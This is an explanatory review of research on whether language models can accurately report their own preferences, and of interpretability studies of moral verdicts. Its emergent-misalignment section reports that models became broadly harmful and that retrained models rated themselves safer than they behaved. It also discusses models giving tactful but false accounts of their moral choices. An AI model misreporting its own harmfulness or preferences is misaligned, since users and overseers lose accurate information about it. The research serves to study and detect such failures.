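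Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general version of the problem. A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state or process it describes. Causal bypassing occurs when an experimenter's intervention changes a model's internal state and also produces an accurate report of that state, but by a route that does not pass through it. Their human example is a person who correctly guesses that they are using a mental shortcut because they have read a popular book about it. The person would have made the same guess even if they had not used the shortcut.

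In the terms used so far, cached self-knowledge can give a faithful explanation but isn't introspection. This matters in practice because a stored fact is correct only for situations like those in training, and no training can supply one for every situation. If the model weighed things differently in an unfamiliar case, a grounded report would change too, while a cached one would stay the same.

To rule out bypassing, an experimenter has to change the internal state in a way that could plausibly produce the right report only through that state. Morris and Plunkett first thought only one experiment had done this. In that experiment, Jack Lindsey, at Anthropic, added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a Claude model's hidden states, and the model could sometimes report that someone had injected a thought. The pattern for capitals has nothing to do with injection,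 so it seemed unable to prompt the report directly.

A commenter on their post suggested that it might do so after all, because if the injection inclines the model to bring up the concept, answering "yes" is a natural way to introduce it. Lindsey got similar results after changing the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", but Morris and Plunkett amended their post to acknowledge the possibility.

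Singh and colleagues later tested open-weight models with a version of the experiment in which the prompt alone sometimes pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often mistook this for an injection, even though the instructions described both possibilities. These models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that their hidden states had been changed.

### Accurate choices come before accurate reports

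In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for grounding inside the network. They repeated the planting experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family and with characters such as Gregor Samsa, who chooses washing machines. They left each original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the calculation in each layer. They trained it only on choices, with no examples of self-report.

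The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the planted preferences long before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its revealed weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Before this training, every model except the smallest was better than chance at reporting its own weights. Atkinson and colleagues suppose that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. When training planted random preferences, the choices changed, but the reports did not change enough to match. A researcher who had tested only the original models could easily have mistaken the agreement between choices and reports for self-knowledge.

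Models of all sizes ended with revealed weights close to the planted ones, at a correlation of about 0.9. But the reports of the smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, never became as accurate as those of the larger models and ended up worse than chance. The smaller models tended to report liking what they avoided in their choices. Nobody has explained this, but repeating common opinion wouldn't produce it, since random preferences agree with common opinion as often as they contradict it.

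The delay may be peculiar to Qwen3. Atkinson and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 models in 15 different ways. Only the 31-billion-parameter version gave accurate reports, and its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor. The delay also depended on whether Qwen3 could reason before replying. When it could, its early reports were much better, perhaps because it could first work through the example in writing, but this result comes from a single run.

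### Looking for a shared cause

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce the choice should also help to produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues first switched off the adapter one layer at a time. This affected the later version of the model, which reported accurately, five or six layers earlier than the version that reported badly. The preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers during training. The researchers suspect that the network's existing machinery for putting information into words can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough.

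They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose self-reports were inaccurate when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate. Training only later layers left the accuracy at about zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer layers.

They then compared choosing and reporting directly. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. One adapter in each pair was attached to the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other to the late version. Both chose well, but only the one on the late version reported accurately. For each adapter, they used attribution patching to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, making one profile for choosing and another for reporting. The similarity of the two profiles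 would be 1 if the same components mattered in the same proportions, and about 0 if the profiles were unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Atkinson and colleagues also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. None of this requires reading the reports, so in principle the method would work on reports that nobody can check.

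The accurate reporters were all built on the late version of the model and the inaccurate ones on the early version, so the higher similarity could come from something else that changed during those 2,000 steps. Atkinson and colleagues also looked at the early version alone, where reports were accurate for some characters and not for others. There, similarity was only weakly related to accuracy (a correlation of 0.20, with an error range that nearly reaches zero).

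The scores also overlap too much to classify an individual model. Some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but come from an unconnected mechanism. They distinguish faithfulness, by which they mean accuracy, from grounding, so a report can be faithful without being grounded.

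Even a high score does not show what kind of grounding the model has. A stored preference for quiet machines might influence both the choice and the report. Changing that preference would then change both, a link that cached self-knowledge does not provide. But the report would describe a standing preference and need not reflect anything that happened during a particular decision. If an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the options, determined the choice, the report could omit it.

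### The nearest thing to a moral version

All of these choices are about goods and services, such as condos and washing machines. Plunkett and colleagues concede in their summary that these aren't the most important setting for a model's decisions. No one seems to have published an experiment that plants random moral weights in a model and then checks whether the model can report them.

The closest study is *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). It relies on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it harmful much more widely. Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure computer code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each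 stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful".

Across 15 versions of the models, measured harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness rose and fell together (a rank correlation of 0.79). The models' training included no descriptions of them as harmful. But the trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, and a model that had learned only this might call itself harmful because it used to answer "harmless". This explanation doesn't apply to the code models, whose self-ratings and measured harmfulness both rose by less.

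The retrained trivia models are the most interesting for moral self-report. On a scale from 0 to 1, their measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, and their self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't equivalent, partly because the researchers counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Still, the self-ratings recovered much more fully than the behaviour did, mainly in the two smaller models. A user who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the models safer than they were.

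Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on moral foundations and compared the results with the models' direct descriptions of their moral outlook. For the code models, the two were sometimes opposed. Agreement wouldn't have shown much either, because the questionnaire is itself a self-report, and a proper test has to compare the models' descriptions with the choices they make.

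### What a moral test would need

Suppose a hospital has one free bed and several boards that might decide who gets it. Two patients differ in how ill they are, how long they have waited, how many dependants they have, whether a doctor has promised them the bed and whether they live locally. The researcher gives each board random weights for these five considerations, trains the model on the boards' choices, and asks it for the weights in a new conversation. The untrained model's reports would again show how accurate reports based on common opinion alone could be.

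Negative weights are harder to justify here than for condos. A board that prefers to break promises is unpleasant, unlike a shopper who dislikes high ceilings, and training a model on the board's choices might change its character more broadly, as training on wrong trivia did. Using only positive weights would avoid this, but then the sign of every weight could be guessed from common opinion. The test would have to rely on the relative size of the weights, and would work best with considerations that people rank differently, such as waiting time and dependants.

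A model that correctly describes a fictional board's priorities is not necessarily describing its own. Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because developers often train models to deny having preferences. They have since run similar experiments in which the model chose for itself, and found similar results, but those choices were also about purchases.

Moral preferences may be harder for models to report accurately than preferences about condos, because developers train models in how to talk about morality. No one minds if a model says it likes low ceilings, but if it had learned to favour richer patients, its training would make it more likely to write that wealth should make no difference. That would be a false description of its choices, even though it is a good moral principle. Morris and colleagues raise a similar worry about people, who may not want to know about their social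 biases, or may know about them and not want to admit it.

A low correlation in a moral test could therefore mean that the model couldn't access the information, or that it could but its habit of tactful speech changed the report. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting two weights of the same size, one respectable, such as a weight for waiting time, and one embarrassing, such as a weight for wealth. Poor access should affect both reports about equally, while tact should mainly affect the report about wealth.

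The researcher could also plant the same preference weights in two copies of the model, attributing them to a fictional board in one and to the model itself in the other. If the first copy reported the weight on wealth accurately and the second did not, the difference would most likely come from how the model has learned to talk about itself.

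## Finding the parts of the network that produce a moral verdict

Atkinson and colleagues switched parts of a model's network on and off to compare how the model chooses with how it reports. Other researchers have used similar methods to study moral verdicts. They look for the parts of a network that lead it to answer "wrong" instead of "justified", then test what those parts respond to.

### From brains to networks

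Neuroscientists connect moral judgment to the brain mainly by recording activity while someone considers a dilemma, or by studying people with damage to a particular region. A region can be active without affecting the judgment, so studies of damage usually give better evidence of a cause.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested five men with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes. In one dilemma, a submarine captain must decide whether to shoot a dying crew member so that the oxygen will last for everyone else. The patients approved of such utilitarian options less often than 11 healthy men did. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has the opposite effect. Because a general effect of brain damage wouldn't push judgments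 in opposite directions, the two results are more informative together.

The patients also said they had relied on emotional instinct, and skin measurements showed increased emotional arousal, so their explanation had some independent support. But there were only five patients, and illness determined which tissue they lost.

Researchers who study language models have far more control than those who study brains. They can observe every unit in the network at once, as *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out. They can also copy the network and rerun the same sentence with the same internal activity, changing only one component. If the answer changes, that edit must be the cause. The measurements are hard to interpret, however, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that artificial networks may store information in a more tangled form than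 brains do.

### Reading, copying and removing

Probing is the simplest way to find out what information a hidden state contains. A researcher collects hidden states from many sentences, some about harmful acts and some about harmless ones, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a classifier might learn to pick out sentences set in hospitals even if the setting never affects a verdict.

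Activation patching tests for a causal effect. It needs two contrasting prompts, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" and the same phrase with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". The researcher scores each answer by adding the probabilities of positive next words, such as "good", and subtracting those of negative ones, such as "bad".

Suppose comforting scores 0.60 and mocking −0.30, a gap of 0.90. The researcher runs the mocking prompt again, but replaces the output of one component with the output it produced for the comforting prompt. If the score rises from −0.30 to −0.21, the component has an effect of 0.09, or a tenth of the gap. Repeating this for every component shows which ones can change the score.

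Removal, also called ablation, is the closest equivalent to brain damage. The researcher replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, so that it no longer carries information about the current prompt, and measures how much of the gap disappears. This shows how far the model depends on the component, while patching shows that the component can change the answer. The two methods can give different results because other components may compensate for the one removed.

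Neither method explains the whole computation. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the advice to treat patching as evidence of a causal contribution in one particular setup. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the results depend on which contrasting prompt the researcher chooses and how they score the answer. A component with a large effect may also just be relaying a result computed elsewhere in the network.

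Many of these experiments concern attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which bring information from earlier words into the hidden state of the current word. In the example, a head might carry information about "mocking" to the last word, where the model computes its answer.

Other experiments study features, which are patterns in the network's activity. To find them, researchers train a separate program, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. One feature might be active in sentences about theft and another in sentences about cooking. Features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. But they come from an approximate description of the network's activity, which can leave out something that matters.

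### Is morality separate from other norms?

A component that changes a moral verdict may have nothing specifically to do with morality. It might respond just as strongly to bad manners.

Psychologists have long debated a similar question about people. Elliot Turiel argued that moral judgments are distinct from judgments about convention, and that even young children treat the two differently. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* cites more than 100 studies in this tradition. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but that calling a teacher by their first name is fine if the teacher agrees.

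Not every study finds that people judge moral and conventional violations differently. *No Fair!* found that most children thought breaking a convention would still be wrong if a teacher permitted it, just as they did about moral violations. Haidt and others see moral judgment as one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. *Questioning origins* (Hufendiek, 2025) describes growing doubt that "morality" picks out a single natural kind.

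*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines which parts of the network produce a moral verdict in 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. Each possibility predicts a different pattern when the content changes and when the word "morally" is removed.

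| The component responds to | Prompts with "morally" | Prompts without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Matters mainly for moral phrases | Matters mainly for moral phrases |
| Judgment by any norm | Matters equally for moral phrases and those about other norms | Matters equally for moral phrases and those about other norms |
| The word "morally" | Matters for every kind of phrase | Matters little for any phrase |

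To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Each pair has a better and a worse version.

| What the versions differ in | Pairs | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent |
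| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming the hedges of a mansion | Hacking the hedges |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
| Quality of a thing or situation | 40 | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended category of each, and the study kept the 227 pairs on which they mostly agreed with that category. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference within a pair was a moral matter, they gave the moral pairs 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Without this check, the study might have included pairs meant to be about manners that most people would see as a moral matter.

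### Almost every head can look moral

Liga and colleagues first searched for important attention heads with a separate set of 73 moral pairs and 32 neutral ones. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly different effects on the two sets. A researcher who stopped there could have concluded that most of the network was devoted to morality.

On average, a head's effect was 2.25 times as large for the moral pairs as for the neutral ones. But the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words, and they described things instead of conduct. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that used the same ending and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03.

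They therefore measured each head's share of the total effect:

share = size of the head's effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

Suppose a head has an effect of 0.08 on a moral pair, where all the effects add up to 0.80, and an effect of 0.04 on an etiquette pair, where they add up to 0.40. The first effect is twice as large, but each is 10% of the total for its pair.

For each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had ranked highest for moral judgment in the original search and tested them on the 227 new pairs. Testing them on the original pairs would have made them look better than they are, because some of the ten will have ranked highly by luck. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers also wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result.

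### The same heads for theft and bad manners

The ten heads were about as important for other norms as for morality. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful specialization for moral content. The result is more convincing because the original search had picked these heads for their effects on moral prompts.

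Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they weren't simply responding to that word either.

That leaves the second possibility, judgment by any norm, but a later comparison suggests that even this is too narrow. The researchers tested the heads on 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody's conduct is in question. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. They seem to help the model evaluate what happens to people as well as what people do.

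The evidence is stronger for the models as a group than for individual models. The confidence interval lay entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 for eight of the 14 models with the word "morally" and for five without it. No model's interval lay entirely above that range in either case.

With "morally" in the prompt, removing the ten heads eliminated a median of 23% of the gap between the better and worse versions of moral pairs, and 28% for other norms. Without the word, the figures were 18% and 21%. Removing ten random heads usually eliminated about 1%, but in four of the models, at least one of 20 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

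The effect was larger on sentences from ETHICS, an established benchmark of moral scenarios. Liga and colleagues used 200 acceptable scenarios, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and 200 unacceptable ones, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two groups' scores by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. So the heads matter for text the researchers didn't write. This test had no matching scenarios about manners or prudence, so the evidence that the heads also matter for other norms comes from the pairs.

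Suppose a model says that mocking a child is wrong and explains that this is a moral matter, not just bad manners. Examining the ten heads can't confirm that explanation, because they contribute in much the same way to moral judgments and to judgments about manners.

The study doesn't fully test Turiel's distinction in models, either. Turiel's evidence came largely from follow-up questions, such as whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. Liga and colleagues measured only whether the models preferred positive or negative words. A model could use the same heads to call both hitting and rudeness bad, but other heads to work out whether permission matters. Patching between prompts with and without the teacher's permission would test this.

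### Features that follow a word

The features are a clearer example of how a component can seem to be about morality. Liga and colleagues searched 14 sets of features from seven of the models and found some in every set that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones.

For the smallest Llama model, the researchers then swapped the last words of the prompts. One set of features had an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.001 on neutral prompts with their usual endings. After the swap, the average rose to 0.096 on neutral prompts ending in "morally" and fell to 0.007 on moral prompts ending in "typically".

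The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 sets. A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" produced between 70% and 99% as much activity as a moral phrase with the same ending. Moving the moral word to the front of the sentence, as in "Morally speaking", reduced the features' activity almost as much as leaving it out. The features respond mostly to a moral word in the position where the researchers measured them, and much less to whether the rest of the phrase is about a moral subject.

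The models may still have other representations of moral content. The features captured little of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed them. Liga and colleagues therefore based their causal claims on the heads.

### Knowing which norm is at stake

The models represent the difference between moral and other norms. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences and then asked them to complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". The models' most probable choice among the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

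The output of the ten heads contains this information too. A classifier trained on it identified the correct standard 83% of the time in the typical model, but a classifier trained on the output of ten random heads did equally well. A researcher using only probing could have concluded that the ten heads were specialised for distinguishing morality from manners, even though the information was available in many places and made little difference to what these heads contributed.

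The information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction in the hidden states (a particular pattern of change in the numbers) that made moral words such as "ethics" more likely. They removed this direction at one layer or replaced it with the direction for another norm. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all. The real effect could be larger, since the same information may remain elsewhere in the network.

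Some models judge harm to others as worse than harm to oneself, but nobody has yet found the parts of the network responsible. Researchers tested this with pairs of phrases that differ only in who might be hurt. One pair contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, with driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly a matter of prudence. Across 14 models, each tested with and without the word "morally", the verdict was stronger for the moral phrase in 11 of the 28 cases and weaker in none. The researchers had found neurons in some Llama models that seemed specific to moral pairs, but removing them weakened the verdicts on both kinds of phrase about equally.

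### When moral value affects grammar and prices

A network can use the same components to evaluate different things and still keep the results separate, as a calculator can add up rents and grocery bills without mixing the totals. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some models do mix different kinds of value.

One study used 17 sentences about acts ranging from very good to very bad, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the morality of the act and the grammar of the sentence were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The correlation was 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B.

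On a scale from −10 to 10, the smaller Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Cho and colleagues didn't ask the model to explain the first rating. If they had, it might well have named a grammatical fault, and that explanation would have been false because the sentence has none.

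A second set of sentences mentioned an object that had nothing to do with the morality of the act, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the act and only 0.30 with the object's retail price. GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, rated grammar independently of morality, but its ratings of economic value correlated at 0.46 with morality and 0.61 with price.

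The evidence about prices is weaker than the evidence about grammar. Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard and didn't collect people's estimates, so we don't know whether people would have kept price separate from morality. Some models may also have rated the economic value of the whole event instead of the watch.

To test whether moral information affects the model's other ratings, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for 48 bad acts from the average for 48 good ones, which gave a moral direction. They then shifted the hidden states along this direction while the model rated grammar or economic value. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this made the grammar ratings more accurate and raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The shift didn't affect ratings of unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. Moral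 information had therefore been interfering with the grammar and economic ratings.

The change, however, reversed the direction instead of removing it. Removal hadn't worked reliably, perhaps because the network stores moral information in several places. If so, the reversed part may have cancelled out other copies of that information. Reversing the direction should have made the bad acts seem *more* grammatical if it were the only source of moral information.

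The interference was one-way, as grammar and price had almost no influence on the models' moral ratings, which closely matched people's. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for mistakes about why a sentence seems ungrammatical than for mistakes about why an act seems wrong.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion begins with the many uses of the word "good" in training text, and that later training reinforces it. Representations of the different kinds of value overlapped in both base and instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

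### What a list of active neurons can't establish

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the model's activity without changing it. They gave the model 54 moral prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley problem, and used a platform from the research group Transluce to list the most active neurons. Each neuron had a short AI-written description of what it responds to. The researchers counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "justice", but excluded 88 neurons as false matches.

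About 5% of the listed neurons qualified. The most active of them typically ranked third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the other prompts. Many of the other prominent descriptions were about the setting, such as trains in a trolley problem or medicine in a story about a doctor.

Dasdan and colleagues caution against concluding that the model's processing is mostly about trains and hardly at all about ethics. A neuron with "moral" in its description might have no effect on the verdict, and one described as responding to railways might help identify who is in the trolley's path, which any sensible verdict depends on. The researchers also ran no comparable prompts without moral content, so it is unclear whether 5% is high or low.

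The activity may not have come before the verdict, because the platform combined activity from the prompt with activity from the model's response. If the model wrote about ethics in its response, that could have activated the ethical neurons regardless of what produced its choice.

The rankings are also uncertain because the researchers kept only one response per prompt for each analysis. Two of the trolley prompts differed only in spacing, yet the first ethical neuron ranked fourth for one and second for the other, and only six of the ten most active neurons were the same.

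Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that words describing the setting determine which features dominate, and that the model then answers within that frame. As alternatives, they suggest that the neurons may simply respond to the words in the prompt, that the setting may be a legitimate part of the reasoning, or that the model may be comparing five deaths with one regardless of the setting. Learned caution about choosing between named groups might explain why the model sometimes declined to decide.

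The data can't separate these accounts. To separate them, an experiment could describe the same dilemma in different words, change the railway neurons, and check whether the verdict changes. The features that turned out to follow the word "morally" are a good reason to run this test before trusting any description.

### From a short phrase to a full deliberation

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Liga and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Cho and colleagues changed the hidden states of three models with up to 24 billion. Outsiders can't patch the leading closed models, because companies don't give them access to the hidden states.

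The moral task was also much simpler than giving advice. Liga and colleagues mostly measured the next word after a short phrase, and they gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without the usual chat format. Their results describe how the models complete a sentence, which may differ from how the models answer a user.

A small change to the task weakened the main finding. When the models had to choose between the two versions of a moral pair, labelled A and B, removing the ten heads reduced their preference for the better one by a median of 24%. But this reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only six of the 14 models. Many studies of moral judgment, including the Moral Machine and the kidney experiments, use this kind of choice, so the same heads may not explain their results.

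Copying a head's output from one prompt to another is also harder when the model writes out its reasoning. Liga and colleagues could do it because both versions of a pair had the same number of tokens. If a model writes several paragraphs about comforting a child and several more about mocking one, the two texts soon differ in length and content, so it is no longer obvious where to copy each output.

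A researcher could avoid this by keeping the written reasoning fixed and patching only the final step. That would show how the model turns finished reasoning into a verdict, but not why it wrote that reasoning. Patching the hidden states before the reasoning begins, then letting the model write freely, would include the effect on the reasoning. But the researcher would need many runs to separate the effect from chance, and further experiments to find which of the hundreds of words that followed passed the effect on to the verdict.

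## Pushing the network toward an ethical theory

Cho and colleagues shifted a model's hidden states along a moral direction, a method called steering. Other researchers have used steering to push models toward a particular ethical theory. If the push makes a model reason more like a Kantian, they may have found what its Kantian reasoning depends on. If so, they could use steering to check a model's explanations. For example, if a model's stated reason for refusing to lie was duty, and a push toward duty made it refuse more often, the explanation would look more credible.

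### How steering works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a dilemma with a neutral instruction, such as to decide and briefly explain why. Record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in one layer.
2. Give it the same dilemma with an instruction to apply Kantian ethics, and record the hidden state again.
3. Subtract the neutral hidden state from the Kantian one, and average the differences over many dilemmas. The result is a steering vector.
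4. Give the model a new dilemma with the neutral instruction, add a multiple of the vector to its hidden state in that layer while it writes, and score the answer.

Unlike probing, steering changes the hidden state, so if the answer changes too, the edit caused it. Researchers usually compare the steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered by random vectors of the same length, because any large enough disturbance might change an answer.

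In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found a direction in three models that distinguishes questions about a rule from questions about outcomes. Pushing Qwen2.5 7B along it shifted the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" about 2.3 times as much as two random vectors did. Shi concludes that the direction is "upstream of behavior".

However, the push made "acceptable" more likely for both kinds of question, so it may have been a general push toward approval. Shi rejects this explanation because, in ten pairs of test questions, the push corrected three answers about rules and changed none about outcomes. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and a push toward "acceptable" can't change an answer that is already "acceptable". Removing the direction had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of the question, not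 that they reason from rules or consequences.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) produced larger shifts on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They partly blocked signals to the units associated only with the unwanted theory, then compared how likely the model was to continue "From a" with "utilitarian" or "deontological". In Llama 2, the utilitarian share was 62% without the intervention, 84% after a push toward utilitarianism and 20% after a push toward deontology. In Vicuna, however, the push toward utilitarianism lowered the share from 81% to 61%.

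Because the two shares always add up to 100%, this measure can't detect an answer becoming both more utilitarian and more deontological. It also records which theory the model names, which may not be the one it applies.

### Comparing a vector with its rival

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) designed a competing-target test that avoids both problems. They built one vector for Kantian deontology and another for utilitarianism, using the same method and the same dilemmas, then scored every response for both theories. The utilitarian vector serves as the control for the Kantian vector.

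They used three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B) and dilemmas from MoReBench and MoralChoice. They built the vectors from 64 dilemmas and tested them on eight others. Another model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it used a theory's standard, applied that standard to the case and based its conclusion on the result. Naming the theory did not count as applying it.

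The main result is a measure called specificity:

specificity = average over both theories of (theory's score with its own vector − its score with the rival vector)

Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12, or about 0.083, would be too small to be useful. This cutoff equals half a point on the six-point scale behind each score.

A written instruction to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with specificity between 0.74 and 0.98. The vectors did not separate the theories. Xu and Sun tried three ways of calculating the vectors at two strengths, and specificity was reliably below 1/12 in all six settings for every model. When they repeated the main setting on 24 more dilemmas, specificity over all 32 was 0.02 for Llama, 0.01 for OLMo and 0.001 for Qwen.

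In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy because it was "ethical, fair, and in line with educational best practices". When instructed to apply Kantian ethics, it wrote about universal laws and about not treating the student as a means. When steered with either vector, it gave nearly the same explanation as without steering.

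The two vectors produced identical text in 19% to 59% of comparisons at the lower strength, depending on the model, and in 5% to 31% at the higher one. The scorer's judgment doesn't affect these comparisons, because identical texts must receive the same scores. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all the identical responses differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered response.

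The pushes in this experiment were fairly weak, at most half the average difference between the hidden states under the two instructions. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12. The vectors therefore moved both scores alike partly because they hardly moved either. Later runs with stronger pushes are better evidence.

During development, three vectors each raised their own theory's score by about 0.1 on four practice dilemmas, more than random vectors did. On the eight test dilemmas, the same three vectors lowered those scores by 0.02 to 0.07.

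### Why the vectors are so similar

An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral one in two ways. It asks for an ethical theory, and it says which one. Subtracting the neutral hidden state leaves both differences in the vector. The utilitarian vector contains the same request for a theory, so the two can be written as:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

Here *s* is the shared part, the average of the two vectors, and *d* is the specific part, half the difference between them.

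In a simplified example, the hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises when the model applies any ethical theory. The second is positive for Kantian reasoning and negative for utilitarian reasoning. If the vectors are v_K = (0.96, 0.28) and v_U = (0.96, −0.28), the shared part *s* is (0.96, 0) and the specific part *d* is (0, 0.28). Each vector's squared length is 0.96² + 0.28² = 1, and the specific part contributes 0.28², or about 8%.

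Now suppose that adding 1 to the first number raises both theories' scores by 0.10, while adding 1 to the second raises the Kantian score by 0.10 and lowers the utilitarian score by 0.10.

| Push | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kantian vector (0.96, 0.28) | +0.124 | +0.068 |
| Utilitarian vector (0.96, −0.28) | +0.068 | +0.124 |
| Specific direction alone (0, 1) | +0.100 | −0.100 |

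A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a random vector would barely change these two. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.124, but the utilitarian vector raises it by more than half as much, so the specificity is only 0.056. A researcher who compared the Kantian vector only with random ones would miss this and call the push a success.

The real vectors are much like this. The cosine between them was 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The specific part therefore made up 5% to 8% of the squared length.

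Xu and Sun also found that the shared part closely matched the change produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory. It matched the change produced by a paragraph of non-moral filler less well. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories had much the same shared part. The shared part may not be specific to ethics, since the part shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective was similar (a cosine of about 0.7).

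### Tone vectors and stronger pushes

Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone to test whether this kind of steering can separate rivals at all. These vectors overlapped much less, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5. The table shows specificity for both pairs. "Full strength" means the average difference between the hidden states under the two instructions.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
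|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Theories, written instructions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Theories, vectors at full strength | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, vectors at double strength | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, written instructions | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tones, vectors at full strength | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, vectors at double strength | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

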